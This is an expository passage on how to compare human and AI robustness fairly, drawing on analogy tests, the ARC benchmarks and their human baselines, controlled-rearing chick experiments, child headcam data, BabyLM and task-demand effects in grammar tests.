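Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger version in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. One of their example prompts swaps b and u, so the alphabet begins a u c d e and ends s t b v w x y z. The task is to change i j k l in the same way that a u c d changes to a u c e. The answer is i j k m, as it would be in the ordinary alphabet, because neither swapped letter is in that part of the alphabet. A solver could get this item right while ignoring the new alphabet.

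Replacing i j k l with q r s t makes the item more informative. In the new alphabet b follows t, so the right answer is q r s b. A solver who answers q r s u has found the rule (replace the last letter with the next one) but applied it to the ordinary alphabet. One who answers q r s t b has misunderstood the rule and added a letter. Both answers score zero, so accuracy alone can't distinguish a failure to see the analogy from a failure to set aside a well-learned sequence.

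Lewis and Mitchell gave problems like these to 263 people and three GPT models. Some of the alphabets had 2 to 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols that weren't letters. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. On these problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell, most steeply with symbols. When the problems included one further complication, such as a target string in reverse order, people scored only 36% and GPT-4 27%, and people also did much worse with symbols than with letters.

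The models might have failed because they couldn't follow the new alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell checked this by asking for the letter just before or after a given one, and the models were usually right. That rules out the simplest version of this explanation, but finding one neighbour is easier than keeping track of an unfamiliar order while also working out a rule.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the earlier critics had misunderstood some of the original test materials. They also reported that a language model could solve the altered problems when it could write and run code. A program can reliably look up a letter's position, so the models' difficulty was probably partly in keeping track of positions. On this evidence, the original errors showed that the models were brittle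 when they had to answer at once, but not that they were unable to find the abstract rule.

Another of Lewis and Mitchell's experiments is more troubling for anyone who relies on invented symbols. Each problem was a three-by-three grid of digits with the bottom-right entry missing.

| Version of the grid | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, missing entry at bottom right | 72% | 81% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |
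| Digits, missing entry anywhere | 77% | 48% |

Changing the symbols barely affected the scores of people or models. Moving the gap lowered GPT-4's score by 33 points, even though it could correctly locate the gap in all nine positions when asked, so GPT-4 apparently depended on the layout. An experimenter who had changed only the symbols would have concluded that GPT-4 was robust on these problems and better at them than people.

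These models date from 2022 and 2023, and Lewis and Mitchell left out models trained to reason step by step, so the figures are a poor guide to how a model from late 2026 would perform.

### The ARC puzzles and what they assume

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is the longest-running attempt to build tests that are new to both people and machines. Chollet introduced it in 2019 alongside a definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the change and apply it to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one shouldn't help with the next.

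The designers try to assume only "core knowledge", a small set of ideas that people have from early in life, because they can't assume that solvers know nothing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the newest version, lists these ideas: objects persist and move as wholes, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The designers exclude numerals, letters, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go".

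A test can assume core knowledge that only one of the learners has. When Dubey and colleagues removed single cues from a game, the cue that let players see where the objects were mattered about as much as any other, so puzzles made of visible objects suit people well. A model may receive the same grid as rows of numbers and have to work out that a block of 3s is one object. If the model fails for that reason, people do have an advantage on the puzzle, but the failure doesn't show that people would learn more from the same starting point.

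The designers also choose puzzles partly because people do better on them than AI does. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Puzzles chosen this way can show that such a gap exists on some problems, but they can't give a fair estimate of its size on new problems in general.

### How well people do on ARC

*H-ARC* (2024) recruited 1,729 online workers to attempt the original puzzles and released their answers and step-by-step actions. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* gives the main results. The workers averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. About ten workers were assigned to each evaluation puzzle, and at least one of them solved it for 99% of the puzzles. People use both 64% and 99% as "the human score", although 64% describes a typical person and 99% describes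 a group that gets credit whenever any member is right.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, requires several steps of reasoning, and a typical puzzle takes people about five minutes, up from 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. Nobody tells the player the goal or the rules, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with the median person who completed the level. The scoring squares that ratio, so a model that needs ten times as many actions as that person earns 1% for the level.

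The designers tested 486 members of the public on candidate games and describe the final set as 100% solvable by humans. They mean that at least two people, out of about ten who tried, completed each game. The same forum post points out that a rule like this lets some very hard items through by luck. If only one person in ten can complete a game and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

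1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26,

so about a quarter of such games would be accepted.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. They add up to 145 completed attempts out of 342, or 42%. momom2, a critic on the same forum, compares the launch claim that humans could solve everything while AI scored under 1% to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The comparison is too harsh, since the rules were public and the models were doing badly, but the human and AI figures measured different things.

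### Scores by late 2026

Models have since caught up on all three versions. The table combines results from the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The rows show little beyond progress over time, because they mix competition entries with commercial models and the three versions use different scoring.

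| Version | Earlier scores | Scores in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% (2020 competition), 53.5% (2024 competition) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (2025 competition) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July), 91.25% (competition, December) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5% (best model at launch, March 2026) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July), 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September), 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, December) |
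| ARC-AGI-3, model keeps its earlier reasoning | | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September), 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, December) |

The last two rows differ in what the model retains between moves. The standard set-up keeps only the notes the model writes, while the other also keeps its hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a threefold gain for an earlier model from keeping the reasoning and compressing long histories. So part of the apparent inability to cope with new games was forgetting caused by the test set-up.

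When its reasoning was kept, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, but that advantage lasted about six months.

### How a new test becomes familiar

The designers of the first two versions kept the official test puzzles private so developers couldn't train on them directly, but developers could still train on very similar puzzles. A developer can have a model write new puzzles in the same style and solve them, check the answers automatically, train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this millions of times. The winners of the 2025 competition openly used artificially generated puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the leading commercial models have had similar practice, intentionally or not.

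Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The model had received an ARC puzzle as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. Gemini 3 had clearly learned the format somewhere, but that doesn't establish that it had seen the test puzzles, or how much the familiarity improved its score.

Practice on similar puzzles is so effective because, when the puzzles are simple, it can cover every combination of operations a test might use. Suppose each puzzle applies two different operations in order, such as reflecting a shape and then recolouring it, and there are 50 operations to choose from. That allows 50 × 49 = 2,450 combinations, so a million random practice puzzles would include each one about 400 times. If each puzzle applies four operations, there are about 5.5 million combinations, and most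 would be missing from the million. Designers can therefore keep a test new for a while by requiring more steps, as they did in ARC-AGI-2, but only the combinations will be new, because each operation will already be familiar from practice.

This kind of practice may help even a model with little general knowledge. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

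For ARC-AGI-3, the designers published 25 games and kept 110 private, and they deliberately gave the private ones different mechanics. They also tested whether new games were distinct, treating two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This standard is lenient because no pair can save more than half if all the programs are as short as possible. A program that solves both games can't be shorter than the longer of the two separate solutions, which is at least half their combined length. Even two identical games, which need only one solution, would save exactly half. Strictly applied, the test would reject near-duplicates but let through games that share most of their rules.

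The official ranking also excludes systems built specially for these games, because human designers can supply much of the skill. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one such system that had scored 100% on the public games by July 2026. In an earlier trial, researchers who had seen three public games wrote supporting software for Claude Opus 4.6. The software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three the researchers had seen, so the software's benefits on unseen games were unpredictable, although the *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes the trial as evidence that such software doesn't carry over to them.

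The private games make it unlikely that GPT-6 Astra had memorized solutions, but outsiders can't tell how much it had trained on similar games, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. Many of the human players had presumably played video games too. The results are therefore good evidence that people no longer have an advantage in working out the rules of small, self-contained games. They are weaker evidence about problems that don't resemble any game, and ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

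### Checks for hidden familiarity

An experimenter can look for familiarity in what a learner does before it gets any feedback. In Dubey and colleagues' original game, nearly every player fetched the key before going to the door, although nobody had told them to. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 did. If a learner shows a preference before the test could have taught it, the preference must have come from outside the test. Gemini 3's colour names are the same kind of evidence.

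Another check is to compare a neutral version of the task with a misleading one. Players took 4.3 minutes when objects had no meaning and 6.1 when they had the wrong meaning, so they were still using what they knew about monsters and coins. In the alphabet problems, answers like q r s u would show that a model was also still using prior knowledge. If the misleading version is no harder than the neutral one, the learner probably isn't relying on the misleading cues.

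The grid experiment suggests altering the symbols, layout and wording one at a time, since a learner can depend on any of them. Researchers should also test each altered version on people to make sure that it is still solvable and no harder for them than the original.

It also helps to run a learner with no relevant experience on the same test. Dubey and colleagues used their trial-and-error program to separate the effect of lost knowledge from that of visual difficulty. The ARC designers use random players and aim for games in which these complete a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. This limit matters because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) found that random search could beat some early games.

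The experimenter can record people's most relevant kind of experience and check whether it predicts their scores. With ARC-AGI-3, that would mean asking volunteers how often they play video games. If regular players need far fewer actions than people who rarely play, the games are not equally new to all the volunteers, and the median volunteer's score depends partly on how many regular players the experimenter recruited.

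## Giving both learners the same experience

Invented symbols and games make part of a test new, but each learner still brings the rest of its experience. A more direct remedy is to control that experience. An experimenter can raise an animal in surroundings that contain only what the experimenter put there, which is called controlled rearing, or record what a child sees and hears. The experimenter then trains a model on the same material. This is the nearest anyone has come to comparing a living learner and a model at the same level of experience.

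The method has four steps. The experimenter fixes or records the living learner's experience, converts it into a form that a model can process, chooses a learning rule for the model, and gives both learners the same test. Any of these steps can introduce a mismatch.

### Chicks raised with a single object

Chicks suit the method because they can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. In 2013 Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and moved each one, still in the dark, to its own white plastic chamber with screens on two walls. For a week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one about 8 cm long that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. Chicks imprint on an object they see early in life, which means they become attached to it and try to stay near it.

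In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object and the other showed an unfamiliar one for 20 minutes at a time, while a camera tracked where the chick went. The familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. The chicks spent more time with the familiar object, even though a new view of it often differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen before than the unfamiliar object did.

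*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes how Wood and three colleagues later gave networks the same surroundings as the chicks. They rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and moved a virtual camera around it, collecting up to 80,000 small images for each of four versions of the chamber. The networks learned from these images without labels. Some learned to treat two altered copies of one image as alike, while others used timing in place of labels and learned to treat images from the same third of a second as alike.

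To test a network, the researchers froze its weights and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart using the network's representations of them. They then scored the classifier on views it hadn't trained on, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Network | Score before training | Score after training in the chamber |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
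| 10 layers, learning from altered copies | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies | 76.1% | 80.3% |

In 2013 Wood concluded that the newborn brain already has the machinery for recognizing objects from any angle. The later paper withdraws that conclusion, because if a general-purpose network can learn the skill from experience in the chamber, we don't need to assume that chicks are born with it. That argument is sound, since a single success is enough to show that the experience was sufficient.

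The scores are weaker evidence of who learns better. The untrained 34-layer network still reached 76.1%, so its design and the classifier must account for most of its final score. The classifier was also given labelled images of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, which no chick received. When the researchers gave it labels from only one range, scores fell but stayed well above chance.

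The strictest version used no labels. The researchers trained an add-on to redraw images of the one familiar object, and counted a network as recognizing that object if it redrew it more accurately than the unfamiliar one. Four of the five networks did so on average. Judging from the reported statistics, the clearest difference was only about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors were roughly bell-shaped, comparing one random image of each object would identify the familiar object about 57% of the time. That is far below the chicks' 88.9%, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because a chick had 20 minutes for each choice and could take in many views.

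The researchers also trained networks on video from cameras worn by adults in daily life. These networks scored about as well as the chamber-raised ones, some a little better and some worse. The researchers take this to show that even a bare room offers plenty to learn from, because a moving viewer gets so many different views of it. But it also means that this test can barely distinguish a chamber-raised network from one with far more varied experience, so matching the experience made little difference to the result.

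Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, argue from similar experiments that transformers don't need more data than newborn brains do. They matched the surroundings but not the number of images, which they compare only roughly. If a chick takes in one image every tenth of a second and sleeps half the time, it sees about 3 million images in a week. The network's 80,000 images are less than 3% of that. However, the network went through them 100 times, which makes 8 million presentations, nearly three times the chick's total. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn from the same surroundings as a chick, but not that it can do so with as little data.

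### When the model has to act

A chick has to walk to the object it recognizes, and Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) required the same of their models in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*. They put 312 learning agents that could move and turn in virtual copies of the chamber and gave them no outside reward. All the chicks had imprinted on their object, but only 37% of the agents did. The gap was even larger on new views, where 87% of the chicks recognized the object, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like what they had seen before.

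The two studies used the same chamber but reached opposite conclusions. Networks much like the agents' visual systems had already learned to recognize the object from images of this chamber, so Pak and colleagues suspect that the agents' failure comes from the parts that handle memory, decisions and movement. The reward rule may also have contributed, because all three rules they tried rewarded an agent for reaching views that were new to it, whereas an imprinted chick seeks out what it already knows.

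When a model fails, it is hard to tell why. The experience may have been too poor, the learning rule may have been unsuitable, or the test may have required some other skill. An experimenter can narrow down the cause by keeping the experience fixed and trying several learning rules, but can't try every rule.

A network's design also affects what it learns. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks learned to recognize objects with ordinary surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* repeated these conditions with two types of network that shared a time-based learning rule. The transformers failed with line drawings, as the chicks had, but the convolutional networks learned from both. The convolutional networks therefore learned more than the chicks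 from matched surroundings, but they were a worse match than the transformers for how chicks learn.

### What the chick already has

Two learners can receive the same images and learn different things from them. Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other (*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, 2024). The chicks saw this thousands of times and never saw the normal event. In the test, the object went behind a screen and stayed hidden. The chicks waited by the screen it had gone behind, just like chicks raised in a normal world. Each group had only four chicks, but all of them behaved this way.

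A network trained to predict the next image in that world would presumably learn that objects swap screens, which is correct in the chamber. The chick's expectation that they don't is wrong there but serves it well in any natural setting, so its apparent failure to learn in the laboratory would look like robustness outside it. Other kinds of experience can still disrupt this expectation. Wood and colleagues note that chicks raised with objects that jump about in plain sight do worse on such tests.

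Some of what a chick has at hatching might come from experience. Before birth, waves of activity sweep across the retina, and the developing brain responds to them. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of these waves, simulated with settings taken from chicks. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shapes, and each successive layer responded to a larger part of the image. Newborn visual systems share these three features, which the untrained transformers lacked.

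This suggests that experimenters could match some prenatal experience too, though it doesn't prove that a chick's brain acquires its structure in the same way. It also makes the system (s in the earlier formula) harder to separate from its experience (e). The eye generates these waves itself before there is anything to see, so evolution may shape the brain partly by supplying its first training data.

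### Cameras on children's heads

Researchers can't raise a child in a chamber, so they record children's ordinary lives. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a network to match each frame with the words someone was saying at the time. In the test, the network had to choose which of four pictures went with a word, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

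| Training | Frames from the child's own video | Photographs of objects on white backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| The child's 61 hours | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| The same, with words and frames shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The shuffled version shows that the network had learned from the pairing of words with sights. The other two rows show that the gap between the child-trained network and CLIP depends on the test. The child-trained network nearly equalled CLIP on the child's own surroundings. It was far behind on the white-background photographs, but those were out-of-distribution for it, whereas CLIP had trained on pictures of that type. The two tests also used different words, so the child-trained network's drop from 61.6% to 34.7% can't be attributed to the new backgrounds alone.

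The recording covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours, so a child who outperforms a network trained on it has had about a hundred times as much experience, as well as the touch, action and social response that a recording leaves out. Until recordings are much more complete, they are better for studying what a model can learn from part of a childhood than for ranking models against children.

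Researchers have since collected more video. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) used 472 hours from three children. As a control, the researchers trained the same type of network on 200-hour samples of other video, which can show whether what a child sees is special in any way.

The conversion step can introduce knowledge that the child never had. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) began with 478 hours of video from the same three children and kept 138. It dropped very short clips and unreliable transcripts, and used another trained model to discard clips whose words didn't fit the picture. This filtering is sensible engineering, but a real child also experiences the confusing moments it removes.

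The largest study so far, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a model can gain from training data outside the children's experience. It used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children in the BabyView collection. To separate learning to see from learning words, the researchers attached the same word-learning component to different visual systems. With a visual system trained on about 1.7 billion internet images, the model chose the right picture 81.6% of the time. With visual systems trained only on the children's video, it beat chance but scored far lower at every amount of data. The 81.6% figure therefore doesn't measure what a model can learn from a child's experience alone.

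Frank and colleagues also used a commercial AI model to classify whether each utterance referred to something in view, and only 10% did. Training on only those utterances raised the score from 81.6% to 88.8%. Children may do some of this filtering themselves by following a parent's gaze or pointing finger, but here a model trained on web-scale data did it for the learner.

To compare the models with children, the researchers converted hours of video into age by assuming 4,000 waking hours a year, which makes 2,441 hours about seven months of life. One-year-olds have had more waking time than that, yet they know few of the test words. Over the following year, their vocabulary grows far more steeply than any model's score did. The children's figures came from parents' reports, and the models were trained on the same data repeatedly in random order, so the two curves don't measure quite the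 same thing. Still, the difference is consistent with the acceleration in Frank's earlier comparison of children and language models.

### A child's number of words

Matching language is easier if the experimenter matches only its quantity. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on a child-sized amount of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out this year's rules. One standard track allows up to 100 million words, about what a person has heard by adolescence, and the other allows 10 million. A new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

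The limits still let entrants go through the text ten times and use as much computing power as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), so a model in the larger track can process a billion words, counting repeats. Not all of the text is the kind children hear, either. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39% of the first edition's collections was developmentally plausible. It also cites a study in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children didn't consistently help models learn grammar, so more realistic text may not produce better models.

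The 2025 challenge ranked entries separately for performance on language tasks and for similarity to people. The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words, and it adjusted which words to hide as training went on. Such a model can use the end of a sentence to work out a word near the beginning, while a listener has to take the words in order. The winning method is therefore a good way to get more out of limited text, but it differs from how a child learns.

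*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) objects that with so little data, a model's behaviour mostly reflects its inductive bias, the leanings built in by its architecture, starting weights and training procedure. The model therefore can't explain human language unless there is independent reason to think that people have the same leanings. The paper also objects to using what children hear to explain how adults process sentences without an argument connecting the two.

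The BabyLM challenge is a fair test of one model against another because every entrant trains on the same text for the same number of passes, so differences in score must come from the systems. It is less fair as a comparison between models and children, who hear words alongside sights, actions and replies. If a model matched a ten-year-old's grammar after 100 million words, it would show that text alone can be enough to learn that grammar, but a model that fell short might only be missing the other things a child has.

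### Children who gain sight late

Early blindness gives some children an unusual visual history without any experimental intervention. Project Prakash treats such children in India and studies how they then learn to see. *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* reports lasting deficits in some aspects of vision, but also impressive progress, even in people who had been blind for years.

Poor eyesight after cataract surgery complicates any comparison with other children. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* compared 23 children treated for cataracts present from birth with 57 typically developing children. Each child saw a man's face looking left or right, then had to touch a balloon on one side of the screen. The typically developing children were faster when the man had looked towards the balloon, even when the researchers blurred the pictures to match the other group's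 eyesight. The late-sighted children got no such benefit, although they could see well enough to make out the man's eyes. Poor eyesight during the test therefore can't explain the difference, so the likely cause is the children's histories.

The order of experience may matter too. Newborns see a blurred world with little colour (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*), and their vision sharpens over time. A child who first sees at the age of eight misses at least part of this sequence. Researchers have imitated this sequence in networks. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, networks trained on grey pictures and then coloured ones coped better when researchers later removed or altered the colour. Networks trained on blurred faces and then sharp ones likewise generalized best across different amounts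 of blur.

If brains work the same way, late-sighted children should rely more heavily on colour and lose more accuracy when a picture turns grey. Researchers can't isolate the effect of order by studying the children alone, because the children missed years of seeing as well as the usual order of visual experience. They can isolate it in networks by changing only the order of the training pictures. Two learners might therefore see the same pictures equally often and still differ in brittleness because they saw them in a different order. Most model training shuffles its data, so training on even a complete recording of a childhood in the usual way would discard the order.

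### Adults and frontier models

Controlled rearing answers the learning question directly, but only for the amount of experience the experimenter provides. If a chick and a network perform equally well after a week in a bare chamber, we still don't know which would do better after twenty years in the world. Their ranking can reverse at different levels of experience, as in the earlier invented example of the driver and the detector.

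For understanding adults, the studies are most useful as tests of claims about what experience can't teach. People often argue that the knowledge behind human robustness must be innate because childhood offers too little evidence to learn it. If a network without that knowledge acquires the skill from recordings of a child's experience, the argument loses its main support, though the knowledge might still be innate. If the network fails, the result supports the argument only slightly, because another learning rule might have succeeded.

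The results carry over even less to frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. The chick networks had at most a few dozen layers and learned from images 64 pixels wide. A frontier model has trained on trillions of words, so a newborn's lack of experience can't explain its failures on an unfamiliar task, and its successes don't show that it could have succeeded with only as much experience as a child has. The experimental design does carry over, because a developer can train two versions of a model, leave one kind of experience out of the second, and measure how much more the second version's performance drops when the test changes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this by removing drawings from CLIP's training data. At the largest scale this is very expensive, and only the developers have the data to do it.

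## Matching instructions, examples and practice

Even when two learners' past experience has been matched, explaining the test to only one of them can make the comparison unfair. Suppose volunteers are told to look for grammatical mistakes, then practise on 40 sentences and find out after each one whether they were right, while a language model is given only the start of a sentence. If the volunteers score higher, they may be better at grammar, or they may just have a clearer idea of the task.

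In the earlier notation, these learners differ in the test conditions, c, as well as in the system, s. If practice helps mostly with the hard items, the learner who practiced will show a smaller loss and look less brittle.

### What people get and what a model can get

Most of what a psychologist does for volunteers has some counterpart for a model, though none is exact.

| What people usually get | Nearest counterpart for a model | Where the counterpart fails |
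|---|---|---|
| Spoken or written instructions | The same words in the prompt, which is the text a model receives before it answers | The words may mention keys or sliders, and a model with only pretraining may continue the text instead of following it |
| Practice trials | Worked examples in the prompt | The model can consult the examples during every question, while people have to remember them |
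| Feedback after each answer | The model's earlier answers and their corrections, kept in the prompt | Many tests start each question afresh, so nothing carries over |
| Long practice | Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task | It changes the model's weights, and may take far more examples than a person needs |
| A chance to ask what a question means | Letting the model ask before it answers | Most tests score the model's first reply |

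Even copying the instructions takes some judgement. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) asked people and language models to rate how formal and careful tweets seemed. People moved a slider, but the models had to give a number from 0 to 100. People also saw two versions of each tweet together, one with conventional spelling and one without. The study tested the models both with pairs and with single tweets. A pair makes the difference in spelling obvious, so a model that sees single tweets has a different task from the people, even if its instructions match theirs word for word.

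*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compares a plain description of each memory task with a transcript of the instructions that human participants received. But the transcript comes with a request to simulate a human participant, so any difference in results could come from the wording or from the request. The request also changes what the task measures, because a model that imitates human forgetting well will remember less. To measure the model's own ability, an experimenter should give it the human instructions without asking it to act human.

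Worked examples are harder to classify than instructions. They show what kind of answer the experimenter wants, which makes them part of the test conditions. But they can also teach the learner how to find that answer, which makes them part of the learner's prior experience.

### Verbs in nested sentences

The clearest case of framing reversing a result involves sentences with one clause inside another, such as:

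The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red.

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are...", "are" has to agree with "keys", and "holds" with "man". "Holds" is the hard verb because "man" stands between two plural nouns. To test a language model, researchers give it "The keys that the man near the cabinets" and compare the probabilities it assigns to "holds" and "hold". The model is right if "holds" gets the higher probability, so guessing would succeed half the time.

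In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested an older type of network on Italian sentences like this one. When the two subjects differed in number, the network got the inner verb wrong more often than right, usually by making it agree with the outer subject ("the keys that the man near the cabinets hold"). They also tested 61 Italian-speaking psychology students, who did better than chance on the same verbs, though only marginally (p = 0.028).

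The students had much more help than the network, which had no instructions, examples or feedback. They knew that some sentences would contain mistakes, and they pressed a key when they noticed one. They judged 540 sentences over two sessions, each beginning with 40 practice trials. After each trial, the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." ("Too bad...").

In considering whether the comparison was fair, Lakretz and colleagues pointed out that the network's training text, at 80 million words, was more than a child hears in three years, and that such sentences are rare both in that text and in ordinary language. This is a reasonable defence of how they matched prior experience, but it doesn't address the test conditions.

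The two tasks also differed in what counted as an error. The network chose between two verb forms, while the students judged whole sentences and made an error when they missed a wrong verb. A third of the sentences were acceptable, a third had a wrong verb, and a third were fillers with other kinds of mistake. If every filler contained a mistake, a student could learn from the feedback that two in three sentences were wrong. A student who then answered "incorrect" two times in three, without reading the sentences, would catch 67% of the wrong verbs. A much weaker bias could produce a margin over chance as small as the students'.

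In a follow-up, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer, in English. The largest made almost no mistakes on shorter sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red". When a three-word phrase was added, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", all four models fell below chance on the inner verb ("holds") if the nouns were plural, singular and plural, as they are here. The researchers called the models' grammar brittle. They again gave the models no examples, and the human data came from the Italian students.

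Andrew Lampinen then gave a model some of the help the students had received. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, Lampinen used Chinchilla, a newer and much larger transformer, and put several example sentences before each test sentence. Chinchilla did better than the students, even on the hardest sentences. Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that, despite their practice, the students seemed to be near chance on their first few hard sentences.

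| | No examples or feedback | Examples or feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 below chance on the hardest sentences | Chinchilla better than the students |
| People | Nobody tested them this way; even after practice, they began near chance | Slightly better than chance |

The original claim that people do better was based on comparing people who had help with models that had none. Lampinen's result shows that a transformer can choose the right verb in these sentences when given examples, so the earlier failures don't reveal a limit on transformers in general. The examples may not account for all of the improvement, because Chinchilla was also a stronger model than GPT-2. But size alone is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-3 is larger than Chinchilla and did no better than chance on the longer nested sentences.

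The reversal also doesn't show that examples would have corrected the Italian network's failure. Lakretz and colleagues had traced that failure to a few units that store whether a noun is singular or plural. In simpler sentences, switching off fewer than four of the network's 1,300 units reduced its accuracy on plural subjects to chance. Once the outer subject occupied these units, the network had no reliable way to store whether the inner subject was singular or plural. Identifying a mechanism like this gives much better evidence of a missing ability than a low score does.

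### How the format of a test hides ability

Developmental psychologists call incidental obstacles that hide an ability, like the cap on answer length mentioned earlier, "task demands". Infants of six to nine months can look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that requires speech would miss what they know.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether such demands matter most for weaker models, as they seem to for younger children. They tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In the more demanding grammar test, they asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and in the less demanding one, they checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability.

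For reasoning problems, the researchers compared writing an answer with choosing between fixed answers. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 comes to mind first. To score the choice, they compared the probabilities of the correct answer and the tempting one.

The less demanding format generally gave higher scores. Its advantage shrank significantly with model size for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for problems like the one about the coat. The advantage also shrank over the course of a single model's training. A demanding format can therefore exaggerate the difference between a weak model and a strong one. It could also exaggerate the difference between a model and a person if the format is harder for one of them.

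Part of this pattern could arise from guessing, however. Suppose a small model knows 20% of the answers and a large one knows 80%. When they have to write an answer, they score 20% and 80%. When they choose between two answers and guess whenever they don't know, they score

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%.

Hu and Frank measured the gap between formats in log odds, the ln(a / (1 − a)) scale used earlier for distorted pictures. The gap is about 1.8 for the small model and 0.8 for the large one, so it more than halves even though neither format hid anything the models knew. The grammar result avoids this problem because both formats offered two options, but it was only just significant (p = 0.046). Word prediction gives stronger evidence (p = 0.005), which guessing can't explain either.

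Comparing probabilities raises another problem when one of the learners is a person. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes a dispute that began when researchers asked models directly whether sentences were grammatical. The models did poorly and tended to say yes. Other researchers then compared the probabilities that models assigned to sentences in matched pairs, and found nearly perfect performance on most constructions. The main exception was nested clauses, on which people were also near chance. Critics replied that nobody can obtain such probabilities from a person, and that people judge a sentence by itself instead of comparing it with another.

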